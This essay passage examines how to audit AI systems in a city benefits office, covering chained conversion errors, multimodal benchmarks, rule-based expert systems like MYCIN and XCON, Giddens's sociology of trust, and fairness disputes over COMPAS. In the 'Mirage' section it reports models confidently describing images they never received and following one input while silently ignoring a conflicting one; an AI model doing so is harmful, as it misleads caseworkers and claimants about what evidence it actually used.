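In information theory, this is called the data processing inequality. If *Y* depends only on *X*, and *Z* only on *Y*, then *Z* cannot contain more information about *X* than *Y* does. A language model that receives a garbled transcript can replace a strange word with a likely one, but this is a guess based on its general knowledge of language. It does not recover what Hale said, so an auditor needs the recording to check it.

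### Separate specialists and separate logs

Each conversion also calls for different expertise. Engineers count wrong words when they test speech recognition and false matches when they test face matching. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, note that tests of text recognition, speech recognition and answering questions about images each use their own measures, which makes the results hard to compare. They propose translating the measures into bands from 0 to 4 but have not yet validated this in practice.

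Even a common scale would not show which errors matter in the benefits office. If the transcriber gets 5% of words wrong, a 600-word call contains about 30 errors. All 30 might be harmless, or the transcriber might have got an important word wrong, such as "loan". A speech specialist can measure the error rate, but only someone who knows benefits law can recognise which words matter. An audit team may therefore need much the same range of skills as the people who built the system.

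The specialists then have to match their records. The letter reader might file its results by scan number, the transcriber by telephone number and the fraud scorer by bank account. If two claimants share a telephone number, an auditor can easily attach a call to the wrong claim.

Auditors can also mistake the order of events when logs use different time zones. Suppose the transcriber logs the end of another claimant's call at 09:05 in universal time, and the summariser logs its page at 10:10 in local time, which in this city is two hours ahead in summer. The call ended at 11:05 local time, 55 minutes after the summary was written. Both logs are accurate, but an auditor who combined them without converting the times would think the claimant's explanation had arrived in time and wrongly blame the summariser for leaving it out.

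### A fault that exists only in a combination

Some faults leave no trace in any one modality. Suppose the office also asks for a photograph of the claimant's doorbell, and a program flags a claim for investigation exactly when the number of adults in the letter differs from the number of names on the doorbell. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each number is one or two with equal probability, and that neither tells anything about the other. Out of 1,000 claims, the office would expect this:

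| Adults in the letter | Names on the doorbell | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 250 | 0 |
| One | Two | 250 | 250 |
| Two | One | 250 | 250 |
| Two | Two | 250 | 0 |

A document specialist who compares the letters with the flags finds that the program flagged 250 of the 500 claims with one adult and 250 of the 500 with two. A photograph specialist finds the same even split. Both could report that the material they examined has no effect on who is investigated.

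Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The flag, which appears on half the claims, also has one bit. Knowing the letter alone leaves the chance of a flag at one half, so the letter provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits about the flag. The photograph alone also provides 0 bits. Knowing both removes all the uncertainty, so together they provide 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The result is exactly zero only because the probabilities are even and independent. If 90% of doorbells had one name, whatever the letter, the program would flag 90% of claims with two adults and 10% of those with one. The letter alone would then provide about 0.53 bits. The document specialist could then make a different mistake and conclude that the program targets couples, when it responds to a mismatch.

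The specialist could find the rule by keeping one photograph fixed, swapping the letter and seeing the flag change. This requires running the whole system with both inputs, and audits of this kind are still scarce. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how an AI system's parts fit together or fit their surroundings. Almost two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. The search dates from late 2024, so it misses more recent audits.

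### Models that answer without the image

A multimodal model can give a correct answer about a picture without using the picture. Researchers check for this by asking the same questions without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) chose 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Each had five possible answers, so random guessing would get 20% right. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them.

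The researchers then replaced the four wrong answers to each question with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without images, GPT-5 fell to 20%, which suggests that it had been using the familiar sets of options as clues. With images, it rose to 90.9%, so it could use them too. An older model, GPT-4o, had the worst score, 3.4% without images, because it usually declined to answer, which a clinician might prefer.

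In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six sets of questions about images and videos. Without the visual material, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. Guessing inflates this ratio. One of the six sets consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, where a model that scores 75% with images would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

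Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large public collection of chest X-rays, without the images. On unseen questions from the same collection, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A program can therefore pass this test without seeing an X-ray. This does not show that the other models passed it in the same way, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

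They also asked the models 200 questions about images without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. In a benefits office, if a scan failed to upload, a model could fluently describe a letter it never received.

Models vary widely in how much they depend on images. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), two small models lost 15.8 and 17.4 percentage points on medical questions when the researchers removed the images. *PathoJev* (2026) reports results for two models on the same set of questions about tissue samples. With images, the smaller model scored 94.6% and the larger one 95.1%. Without them, the scores fell to 62.1% and 86.2%. A buyer who saw only the scores with images would think the two models nearly interchangeable.

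A model that answers a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it has it. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, gives several reasons a model might not need the image. For example, the question may already contain the decisive facts, or general knowledge may rule out the other options. *Mirage Probes* (2026) adds that a single output cannot show whether the model relied on the image, so researchers have to compare the model's responses with and without the image.

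Varying the text as well can make the comparison more precise. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) gives models the answer choices alone, then the choices with the question, with the image, and with both. An auditor could test a case summariser in the same way, by supplying the letter alone, the call alone, both, and neither.

Training can reduce the problem. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), researchers trained ten models to refuse when the image did not support an answer. When the image was blank or wrong, the models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of questions before training and 3–18% afterwards. The remaining failures involved wrong images of the same type as the correct one, and the models also began to refuse some questions with valid images. For the benefits office, an example of such a wrong image would be another claimant's letter in Hale's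 file, which is a more likely accident than a blank page.

### When picture and sound disagree

Withholding an input shows whether a model can do without it, but not what the model does when two inputs conflict. Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) built the *C3PO* benchmark to test this, using real videos, images and recordings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and described the extra material each one needed, and other models generated the sounds and pictures. The number of samples is given as 3,404 in the abstract but 3,342 in the results.

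Some questions require a model to combine evidence. A silent video might show a whole procedure while a narrator describes only the second half, and the model has to name the steps the narrator left out. Other questions contain a deliberate contradiction, such as a video that shows what caused an event while the narrator confidently blames something else.

People answered 88.64% of the questions correctly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 73.17% correctly, and the best openly available one, Qwen3-Omni, 43.98%. Accuracy depended greatly on how the conflict arose. Across ten models, it averaged 61.6% when the material included an explicit disclaimer, such as a remark that a ruler in the picture was only illustrative, but 5.5% when the narrator named the wrong cause and only the video contradicted him.

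Between 86% and 95% of the failures occurred because the model followed one modality and ignored the others. If the same happened in the benefits office, a model that received both Hale's bank record and her call might rely on the record and ignore what she said, without reporting that the two conflicted.

The ranking is less reliable than the general finding. Gemini generated the questions and ranked first, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that generating them may have given it an advantage. Qwen3-Omni graded most of the answers that did not match word for word, including its own. Several models gave about 90% of their attention to text, but attention can be high where no useful information flows, so the wrong answers are better evidence than the attention figures.

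### Faults between institutions

Records can also cause problems when they move between organisations that each follow their own rules. Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Data Patching*, interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had struggled to use a document from one institution at another. One man's identity card gave his first name as "Mohammad", while his university certificate gave it as "Md.", a common short form. Neither record was wrong, but a recruitment board flagged the mismatch, and he had to get a letter from the university.

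Rahman and colleagues give three reasons why auditing each institution separately can miss such faults. First, the institutions may not share a standard. A training centre confirmed its certificates by letter, while a government office accepted confirmation only through an online portal that the centre did not use. Each followed its own procedures, but the applicant could not use his certificate.

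Second, nobody may be responsible for the handover. When one family's area moved from a rural council to a municipality, the municipality accepted the family's old tax receipts as genuine but did not have the matching records. The rural council had them but no longer had the authority to update them.

Third, a link that once worked may disappear. A woman's old-age allowance stopped when payments moved to mobile banking, because her record was missing from the new system and her identity and telephone details did not match. An auditor could have approved both systems without noticing that her record had not been transferred.

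People often repair these gaps at their own expense, a practice Rahman and colleagues call data patching. One patient repeated medical tests at a second hospital for about $250 and got almost the same results. An auditor who looked only at whether he received treatment would count the case as a success. Rahman and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare what each institution recorded with what the person went through.

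All the participants had experienced difficulties, so the interviews cannot show how common these faults are. At least one of the faults arose within a single institution. A land office refused to process a woman's inheritance papers unless she brought a male relative, and an auditor could have found this by examining that office alone.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used the Home Office's travel data to look for people who claimed Child Benefit after moving abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that HMRC confirmed ineligibility in 54% of the matches it investigated in a pilot, but only 38% in the first full rollout, when it opened 23,794 enquiries. HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative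 attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that some of the travel data consisted of unused airline bookings. An accurate record of a booking can still be poor evidence that someone has emigrated. In *Child Benefit* (2026), the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC had removed a check against payroll records, which wrongly drew some people in, and had since restored the check. A current payroll record could have shown that a supposed emigrant was still working in Britain, but only if someone compared it with the travel record.

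Corrections can get lost between organisations too. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced a border system called Helios, in which staff could no longer amend a wrong record and had to ask the owner of the original data to do it. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports that in the first ten days staff sent 87 requests to the team that had handled corrections in the old system, but that team could not change records in the new one. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

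### Decision provenance and its limits

An auditor following a record across these steps needs to know where it came from and what each program or person did to it. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording this systematically. Decision provenance covers the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, including further decisions that depend on it.

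For Hale's claim, such a record would link the refusal to the €810 figure, the figure to a version of the letter reader, and that version to a particular scan. It would also show that the caseworker never opened the scan. The auditor could trace the refusal back to the misread digit, then find other claims that the same version had handled.

The chain usually breaks where data passes to another program or organisation, because each keeps its own records and may not share them. Singh and colleagues see this loss of visibility as a central obstacle to accountability. Even a complete chain can show that a figure was used without revealing that the figure is wrong, and it does not give anyone the authority to correct someone else's record.

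Records may be unreadable to the people who need them. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, point out that what is meaningful to a technical auditor may be very different from what is meaningful to a user. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to be owed an explanation.

Suppose the full record of Hale's claim has 1,200 entries, most of them version numbers, timestamps and file codes. An engineer could use it to find the error in an afternoon. Hale needs only two sentences: "We read your monthly income as €810. Please check this against the attached copy of your letter." Someone has to select those facts from the record, which is one more conversion that can leave out what matters. Hale can check the figure against her own letter, but she has to trust that whoever selected the facts left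 out nothing else that counted against her.

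## The two meanings of "expert system"

Dora Hale depends on two forms of knowledge she cannot check, both called "expert systems". In computing, an expert system is a program that applies knowledge taken from human specialists, usually as if-then rules. In sociology, the term means organised technical or professional knowledge that laypeople rely on without mastering it, such as medicine or civil engineering. The city's entitlement program is a rule-based expert system. The benefits office, with its staff, procedures and suppliers, is part of a social expert system, and would be even if it used no computers.

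### Facts, rules and an engine

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reviewed several early projects and reserved the term "expert system" for programs that represent their knowledge explicitly and can use it with some flexibility. An ordinary payroll program does not qualify, because its programmers have built its knowledge of accounting and tax into one fixed calculation. If the program kept its tax rules separately, it could also use them to work out how two more deductions would change an employee's tax.

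Such a program has three main parts: facts that describe the case, rules that state which conclusions follow from which conditions, and an engine that selects which rules to try and chains them together, so that the conclusion of one rule can satisfy a condition of another.

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. One of its rules was that if an organism was round and gram-negative (a staining test result), there was strong evidence that it was *Neisseria*. The rule had a certainty factor of 0.8, a measure of how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion.

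The engine worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that could do so, then treated each condition in those rules as a new goal. If no rule could help, it prompted the doctor for the information. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how MYCIN recorded every goal in a "history tree", along with the rules it tried and why any of them failed.

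This record allowed the doctor to question the program. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN answered that this would help determine the organism's category, and displayed the rule it was trying, with three conditions established and one still open. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up a level in its reasoning and explained that the category would help identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to move down a level and see the basis for a conclusion. When asked how it had established that the organism was gram-negative, MYCIN displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

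### A refusal in four rules

A small version of the city's entitlement program might contain these rules:

1. If the household has one member, the income limit is €700 a month.
2. If monthly income is no higher than the income limit, the claimant passes the income test.
3. If monthly rent is no higher than €650, the claimant passes the rent test.
4. If the claimant passes the income test and the rent test, the claimant is entitled.

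The program holds three facts about Hale: a household of one, an income of €810 and a rent of €540. The engine starts with the goal of establishing whether she is entitled. Only rule 4 can establish this, and its first condition is the income test, so the engine checks rule 2. That rule compares her income with a limit, which the engine gets from rule 1 as €700. Her income is above the limit, so rule 2 fails, rule 4 fails with it, and the engine returns "not entitled".

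| Question about the decision | Answer from the trace |
|---|---|
| Why did the program need the household size? | To find the income limit for the income test |
| How did it reach "not entitled"? | Rule 4 failed because Hale did not pass the income test |
| How did she fail the income test? | Rule 2 compared €810 with €700 |
| How did it get the limit of €700? | Rule 1, for a household of one |
| How did it get the income of €810? | The letter reader supplied it |
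| Why did it not consider her rent? | Rule 4 had already failed |

An auditor can follow every step, change a fact and run the program again. If the income is changed to €310, rule 2 succeeds, the engine goes on to rule 3, and Hale is entitled. Nobody could learn nearly this much from the fraud score. But the trace goes back only as far as the letter reader, just as MYCIN's went back only as far as "You said so".

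The trace also doesn't show that the programmer chose to treat a failure to prove entitlement as a refusal. None of the four rules states that anyone is *not* entitled, yet a claimant with a missing document could get the same answer as one whose income is too high. A more cautious design would return "unknown" and send the claim to a caseworker.

### Why readable rules do not make a readable system

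MYCIN's developers hoped that medical students could learn from its rules, since doctors had supplied them and the program could print them in English. The attempt went badly because, as Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the rules lacked much of what a student needed.

One MYCIN rule advised against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug is deposited in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN held no record of this reason. A student could follow the rule without being able to judge when a dangerous infection might justify an exception. In rules about the causes of disease, MYCIN's certainty factors generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment. An auditor who read a factor of 0.8 as a probability of 80% would have misunderstood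 it.

MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so it often asked a particular question first because someone had typed that rule first. Within a rule, the order of the conditions could reflect a doctor's strategy that nobody had written down. Clancey also found rules that existed mainly to control when other rules ran.

The benefits office could have the same problem. Suppose another claimant who lives alone has an income of €810 and a rent of €700, and so fails both tests. Because rule 4 checks income first, his letter will give income as the reason. If a programmer swaps the two conditions, the claimant will still be refused, but his letter will give rent as the reason, and he might spend his appeal disputing the wrong figure.

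New rules can also change the effect of old ones. Suppose the city connects the program to bank records and adds a fifth rule that counts any unexplained deposit as income. An official then corrects Hale's wages to €310. Her brother's €500 loan has no explanation on file, because the call transcriber wrote "alone" instead of "a loan", so the program adds it to her wages and gets €810 again. It refuses her a second time under Rule 2, which has not changed.

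Four rules form six pairs that might interact, 750 rules form about 281,000, and 6,200 form about 19 million. Most pairs never affect each other, but someone has to know which ones do.

The best-documented example of such growth is XCON (originally R1), which the American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation developed with Carnegie Mellon University. It checked customers' orders for missing or incompatible parts and worked out how to arrange the components, about 90 in a typical machine. Three earlier attempts with conventional programming had failed, partly because engineers found it hard to see how the pieces of those programs interacted.

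| Stage | Rules in XCON | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 1980 | About 750 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| Digital's own staff take over maintenance | About 1,000 | Polit |
| Mid-1980s | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 article | About 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 article | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The last two figures appeared only a year apart, so part of the jump may come from different dates or ways of counting, but the upward trend is clear. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of the rules changed every year. That is 3,100 rules, or roughly 12 every working day. If the changes were spread evenly, about 775 rules would have changed by the time an auditor finished a three-month examination of XCON.

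Only a small group knew how to make these changes. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit recalls that most of the engineers who took over XCON had no expertise in AI, and none knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course for maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

Bobrow and colleagues still considered XCON worth the money. By their account it took more than 50 person-years to develop and was expensive to maintain, but it handled over 97% of orders for one family of computers. They also report that Digital sorted reported problems by cause, such as a wrong rule, a missing rule or an error in the input, and made a specific person responsible for each kind. A benefits office could do the same. Hale's misread wages would then have gone to whoever handled input errors.

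Governments still use rules engines. OpenFisca, an open-source engine that began in the French administration in 2011, calculates taxes and benefits from legislation that programmers have turned into code. They write each quantity as a formula and store amounts such as income limits separately, with the dates when they apply. The engine works out which other quantities a calculation needs and can return a trace of the intermediate results. A councillor could probably check a dated income limit against the regulations, but she would need help with the formulas. The programmer might need help with them too, since computer scientists have misread the US Bankruptcy Code.

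As a student, Clancey labelled his printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. Similarly, an auditor with a complete printout of an entitlement program may still have to interview the people who wrote it.

### Giddens's expert systems

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, the sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990) uses "expert system" to mean the technical and professional knowledge that organises much of the world people live in, rather than a program. For example, he climbs the stairs at home without fear, though he knows little about how the architect and builder made them safe. When he drives to the airport, he relies on the designers of the car, the road and the traffic lights. Most people consult a lawyer or an architect only occasionally, but they depend on expert knowledge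 all day.

This trust is partly faith, because the layperson has not mastered the knowledge and usually cannot test it. It also rests partly on experience, since stairs generally hold and aeroplanes generally land. Regulators support it further by licensing machines and overseeing aircraft manufacturers. Giddens maintains that some faith remains even so.

His argument from experience is strongest where failures are easy to see. Someone whose stairs collapse knows that the builder got something wrong. Someone whose fraud score is 20 points too high may never find out, and a caseworker who reads only the summary could sign wrong refusals for years and still feel that the system worked. Years of apparently smooth operation are therefore much better evidence about staircases than about fraud scores. (When a layperson has good reason to trust a particular expert is a separate question.)

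Laypeople meet representatives of these systems at what Giddens calls access points, such as when a patient sees a doctor or an airline passenger meets the cabin crew. The crew's calm probably reassures passengers as much as accident statistics do, even though passengers know that their safety depends on the whole aviation system. One bad encounter at an access point can also damage trust in the entire system.

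Professionals at these points keep much of their work out of sight. Giddens gives some innocent reasons, such as the need to concentrate, and some less comfortable ones. Patients would trust a hospital less if they knew every mistake made on its wards, and experts generally assume that people feel safer without seeing how often luck is involved. An auditor's job is to examine this hidden work. A caseworker's courtesy may reassure Hale at the benefits office, but it isn't evidence that the letter reader can tell a 3 from an 8.

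The caseworker cannot tell either. Hale sees him as the system's expert, but the caseworker relies on four suppliers whose work he has never examined. *Patient Knowledge and Trust in Health Care*, which applies Giddens's idea to medicine and public administration, describes such systems as almost impossible to understand, even for the people directly involved in them.

### Trust or resignation

People may use a system they do not trust. Szerszynski (1999), in *Risk and Trust*, reports this objection from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who argued that public expressions of trust can hide private distrust. Wynne and two colleagues had studied people living near the nuclear industry in West Cumbria, north-west England. The residents' trust seemed to be more a condition of living there contentedly than something they felt. One said, "we have to believe them".

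Giddens had partly anticipated this. He wrote that trust in such systems is often a "tacit acceptance of circumstances in which other alternatives are largely foreclosed", and that nobody can opt out of them completely. A householder can learn to fix the boiler after being let down by heating engineers, but can hardly stop using money after being let down by the monetary system. Bad experiences may then lead to resigned cynicism. But Giddens denied that the relationship was entirely one of reluctant dependence. He and Wynne therefore describe much of it in the same way, and differ mainly over whether to call it "trust".

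Szerszynski offers another interpretation. People who say they trust an institution may be trying to hold it to its duties, much as a parent might tell a teenager "I'm trusting you with the car". He cites a study of people living near hazardous chemical plants in Britain, who said they would turn to the companies first for information. When the researcher questioned them further, they said they wanted to make clear to industry that informing the public was its responsibility. Szerszynski concedes that such attempts may be futile and that the company may never hear of them.

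Both studies show that an auditor cannot infer trust from use, though neither can show how common resignation is. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* likewise notes that patients who distrust a health system may still accept its use of AI because they have no alternative. Hale is in a similar position, since she cannot take her claim to a competing office. The city also should not take a low number of appeals as a sign that claimants are satisfied, since some may not know they can appeal and others may think it pointless.

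### Hard cases

A language model that gives medical advice is not a rule-based expert system, because its knowledge lies in trained parameters rather than in separate rules that an engine applies and a doctor could read. If a patient asks why it recommended a drug, its answer may look like MYCIN's trace, but the answer is newly generated text and may not match the process that produced the recommendation. In Giddens's sense, the model can be part of an expert system, along with the company that runs it, the medical research it learned from and any regulator that has approved it. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* notes, drawing on Giddens and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, that trust in a health system depends partly on trust in its representatives. A patient who consults only a chatbot may never meet a representative, so the system may lack an access point.

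Whether a fraud-scoring model is an expert system in the computing sense depends on how its developers built it. If experienced investigators decided that each change of address should add ten points, a program that applied their rules would qualify, even if the city kept the rules secret. The city's actual model does not qualify, because its supplier trained it on past data. It is part of an expert system in the social sense, but Giddens's account does not fit the claimant's position well. The caseworker relies on the score, and taxpayers rely on it to catch fraud, but Hale is only subject to it.

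An auditing firm is clearly an expert system in Giddens's sense, since investors depend on its work without being able to repeat it. Its staff may follow a manual full of if-then instructions, but the firm is not an expert system in the computing sense, which refers to a program. The firm also gives outsiders a reason to rely on other expert systems, as Giddens thought regulators did, although the outsiders must then trust the auditor. If the firm uses software to select suspicious transactions by rule, that software may be an expert system in the computing sense.

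"Mixture-of-experts" models cause the most confusion, because their "experts" are neither programs with rules nor professionals. They are parts of a neural network. As *MoE Lens* (2026) explains, the design makes large language models cheaper to run by using only some of their parameters for each input. A typical layer contains several small networks, the experts, and a router that chooses among them for each word or part of a word. With eight experts, the router might pick the third and sixth and give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For an input *x*, the layer's output is then:

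*y* = 0.7 *E*₃(*x*) + 0.3 *E*₆(*x*)

The other six do no work on that word. The next such layer has its own experts and makes its own choice.

Researchers disagree about how far these parts specialise by subject. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, examined ten models and found evidence that some do. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports specialisation in broad areas such as computing and mathematics, and in narrower areas within them, such as the Java programming language and code for web pages. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) instead describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays much the same whatever the subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts mostly perform narrow operations, such as keeping syntax or formatting correct, though some come close to covering a subject.

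Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines individual neurons, the units inside each expert. Neurons that matter for a subject tend to be concentrated in a few experts, but many of those neurons also matter for other subjects. The router can therefore send legal text, for example, to certain experts more often without any of them specialising in law.

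Even if strong evidence showed that these parts specialise, they would not be specialists in the ordinary sense, because nobody can ask one for its opinion, check its qualifications or hold it responsible. If a supplier tells the city that its case summariser contains 64 experts, the councillor learns something about how the model is built, but not whether it can handle housing benefit cases.

Rule-based and social expert systems both store knowledge where the people who use it cannot easily examine it. Hale's income limit is in rule 1, which she will probably never see, and the reasons for setting it at €700 are in old files and the memories of officials. The city could print all four rules on half a page, but an auditor would still have to find the people who know why the city has them, who last changed them and whether anyone compared them with the regulations.

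## Whether people without specialist training can audit an AI system

A councillor who had read all four rules of the entitlement program would still answer for a letter reader, a call transcriber and a fraud score that she cannot read. One might conclude that people in her position cannot audit the system at all. The argument has three premises:

1. An audit needs a justified judgement that a system meets a criterion.
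2. That judgement needs an understanding of how the system produces its results.
3. People without specialist training lack this understanding and cannot acquire it in time.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. The premise about justified judgement comes almost directly from the definition of an audit, but it leaves out audits that end in a finding of failure, which can need far less evidence. Suppose the contract requires the letter reader to record every income correctly. Dora Hale wrote €310 and the record shows €810, so anyone who can read both can identify a breach. If the contract instead allows errors in 2% of letters, her case is almost no evidence of a breach, and the auditor has to estimate the error rate. How much a non-specialist can establish depends partly on how the criterion is worded.

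### Judging a system by its results

The easiest claim to attack is that judging a system requires understanding how it works. A cook can test a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram bag of sugar without knowing what is inside the scale. An outcome audit tests an AI system in the same way, by comparing only its inputs and outputs. An auditor of the benefits office could take 2,000 settled claims and count how often the program's income figure differs from the one in the letter. She could also submit the same invented claim twice, changing only the claimant's name, and check whether the fraud score changes.

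Audits of this kind have changed products. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that companies selling face-analysis software improved it after an audit publicized disparities in its performance. New York City's law on hiring tools also relies on comparing outcomes.

An outcome audit doesn't require knowledge of the model, but the people who design one usually have training in measurement. They need to know how to draw a sample, which groups to compare and how large a difference chance could produce.

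### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known outcome audit is ProPublica's study of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether someone will be arrested again. The journalists used records from Broward County, Florida, that included each person's score, criminal history, sex, race and any later arrest. They did not need the formula to show that black arrestees were wrongly rated high-risk more often than white arrestees. The developer defended the score as calibrated.

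An invented example shows how both could be right. A score sorts 1,000 people from each of two groups into high and low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 400 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high risk and arrested again | 350 (70% of those rated high) | 175 (70%) |
| Rated low risk and arrested again | 150 (30% of those rated low) | 225 (30%) |
| Rated high risk but not arrested again | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |

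In both groups, people rated high risk have a 70% chance of being arrested again, so the score meets the developer's definition of fairness. Among people who were not arrested again, the score wrongly rated 30% of group A as high risk, compared with only 12.5% of group B. ProPublica objected to this difference.

A better programmer could not have removed the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group arrested again, *v* the share of those rated high who are arrested again, and *m* the share of those arrested again whom the score had rated low. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out in 2017 that the definitions alone give:

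false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.429 × 0.7, or 30%, for group A and 0.667 × 0.429 × 0.4375, or 12.5%, for group B. If the groups have the same *v* but different *p*, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same *m*, unless *v* is 0 or 1, meaning that none or all of the people rated high are arrested again. Vadlamani and colleagues report that they confirmed both sides' claims about the real tool using an auditing program called AVOIR.

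In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) describe another definition of fairness, demographic parity, which requires similar outcomes for every group. The invented score fails this test because it rates half of group A and a quarter of group B as high risk. Daish and colleagues add that when groups differ in the relevant quality, a decision-maker can satisfy demographic parity by picking people arbitrarily until the shares match.

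Someone who cares most about not detaining harmless people has reason to side with ProPublica, while someone who wants a "high" rating to mean the same thing for every defendant has reason to side with the developer. Engineers have no special authority over this choice. It belongs to courts and legislatures, although they needed a statistician to tell them that they had to make it.

Non-specialists can also question the data. COMPAS predicts arrests, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A defence lawyer who has never trained a model might notice this before the system's developers do.

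### How many cases are enough

Outcome audits are weakest against rare faults. Suppose the letter reader makes a certain serious mistake once in 1,000 letters. The chance of seeing no instance in *n* randomly chosen letters is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

So she needs 2,995 letters. At 20 minutes each, this is about 125 eight-hour days.

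She also has to recognise the mistake when she sees it. Anyone holding the letter can spot a misread income, but someone who does not know benefits law might miss most cases where the system wrongly applied a rule on student households.

| Share of instances the auditor recognises | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| All | 2,995 |
| Half | 5,990 |
| One in five | 14,978 |

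Checking 2,995 letters would take her about two and a half years at the same pace. If she recognised every mistake and found none, she could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below one in 1,000. An office with 40,000 claims a year could still give nearly 40 people a wrong decision.

A specialist can check fewer letters. An engineer who knows that the reader confuses 3 with 8 in dim photographs would check only dim photographs of letters containing those digits. If the mistake occurs in one in 20 of these, checking 59 gives the same 95% chance of finding it. The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Understanding the mechanism is not strictly necessary for a justified judgement, but for rare faults it can cut the work from months to days.

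### What ordinary users notice

Users without engineering training can also know where to look for harmful behaviour in an AI system. In 2020 Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic cropping of photographs favoured white faces, and tested it by posting pictures containing one white and one black face. Hong Shen and colleagues used such cases in 2021 to describe "everyday algorithm auditing", in which users detect and investigate harmful behaviour during ordinary use. In 2022 Alicia DeVos and colleagues studied how people search for such behaviour, and found that their own experiences of bias guided what they tried and what they recognised as harmful. *WeAudit* (2025) notes that Twitter launched a "bias bounty" in 2021, inviting users to look for harmful biases in the cropping algorithm.

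Non-specialists may have some of the understanding an audit needs, because part of it is about people rather than software. According to *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), users often discover biases in image generators that expert auditors miss. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) gives the example of stereotyped images of non-Western cultures. Someone from the culture depicted may see at once what is wrong with such an image, while an outside researcher may not think to request one.

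Users have another advantage when faults are rare. If the letter reader's mistake affects 40 claimants a year, an auditor who draws 300 claims at random has only a 26% chance of including any of theirs. But all 40 claimants have their own letters, and if a quarter of them complained, the office would have ten reports of the same fault, provided someone filed them together.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes the research on user audits as mostly small case studies, which share the difficulty of combining reports and getting anyone to act on them. *WeAudit* cites a study of AI companies in which staff struggled to make users' findings usable.

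Complaints also give a skewed picture. If the reader took a claimant's income of €810 for €310, she would receive a benefit she was not entitled to and would be less likely to complain. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* similarly criticises current methods for depending on people to report bad experiences, which can miss harms that arise from how someone uses a personalised system.

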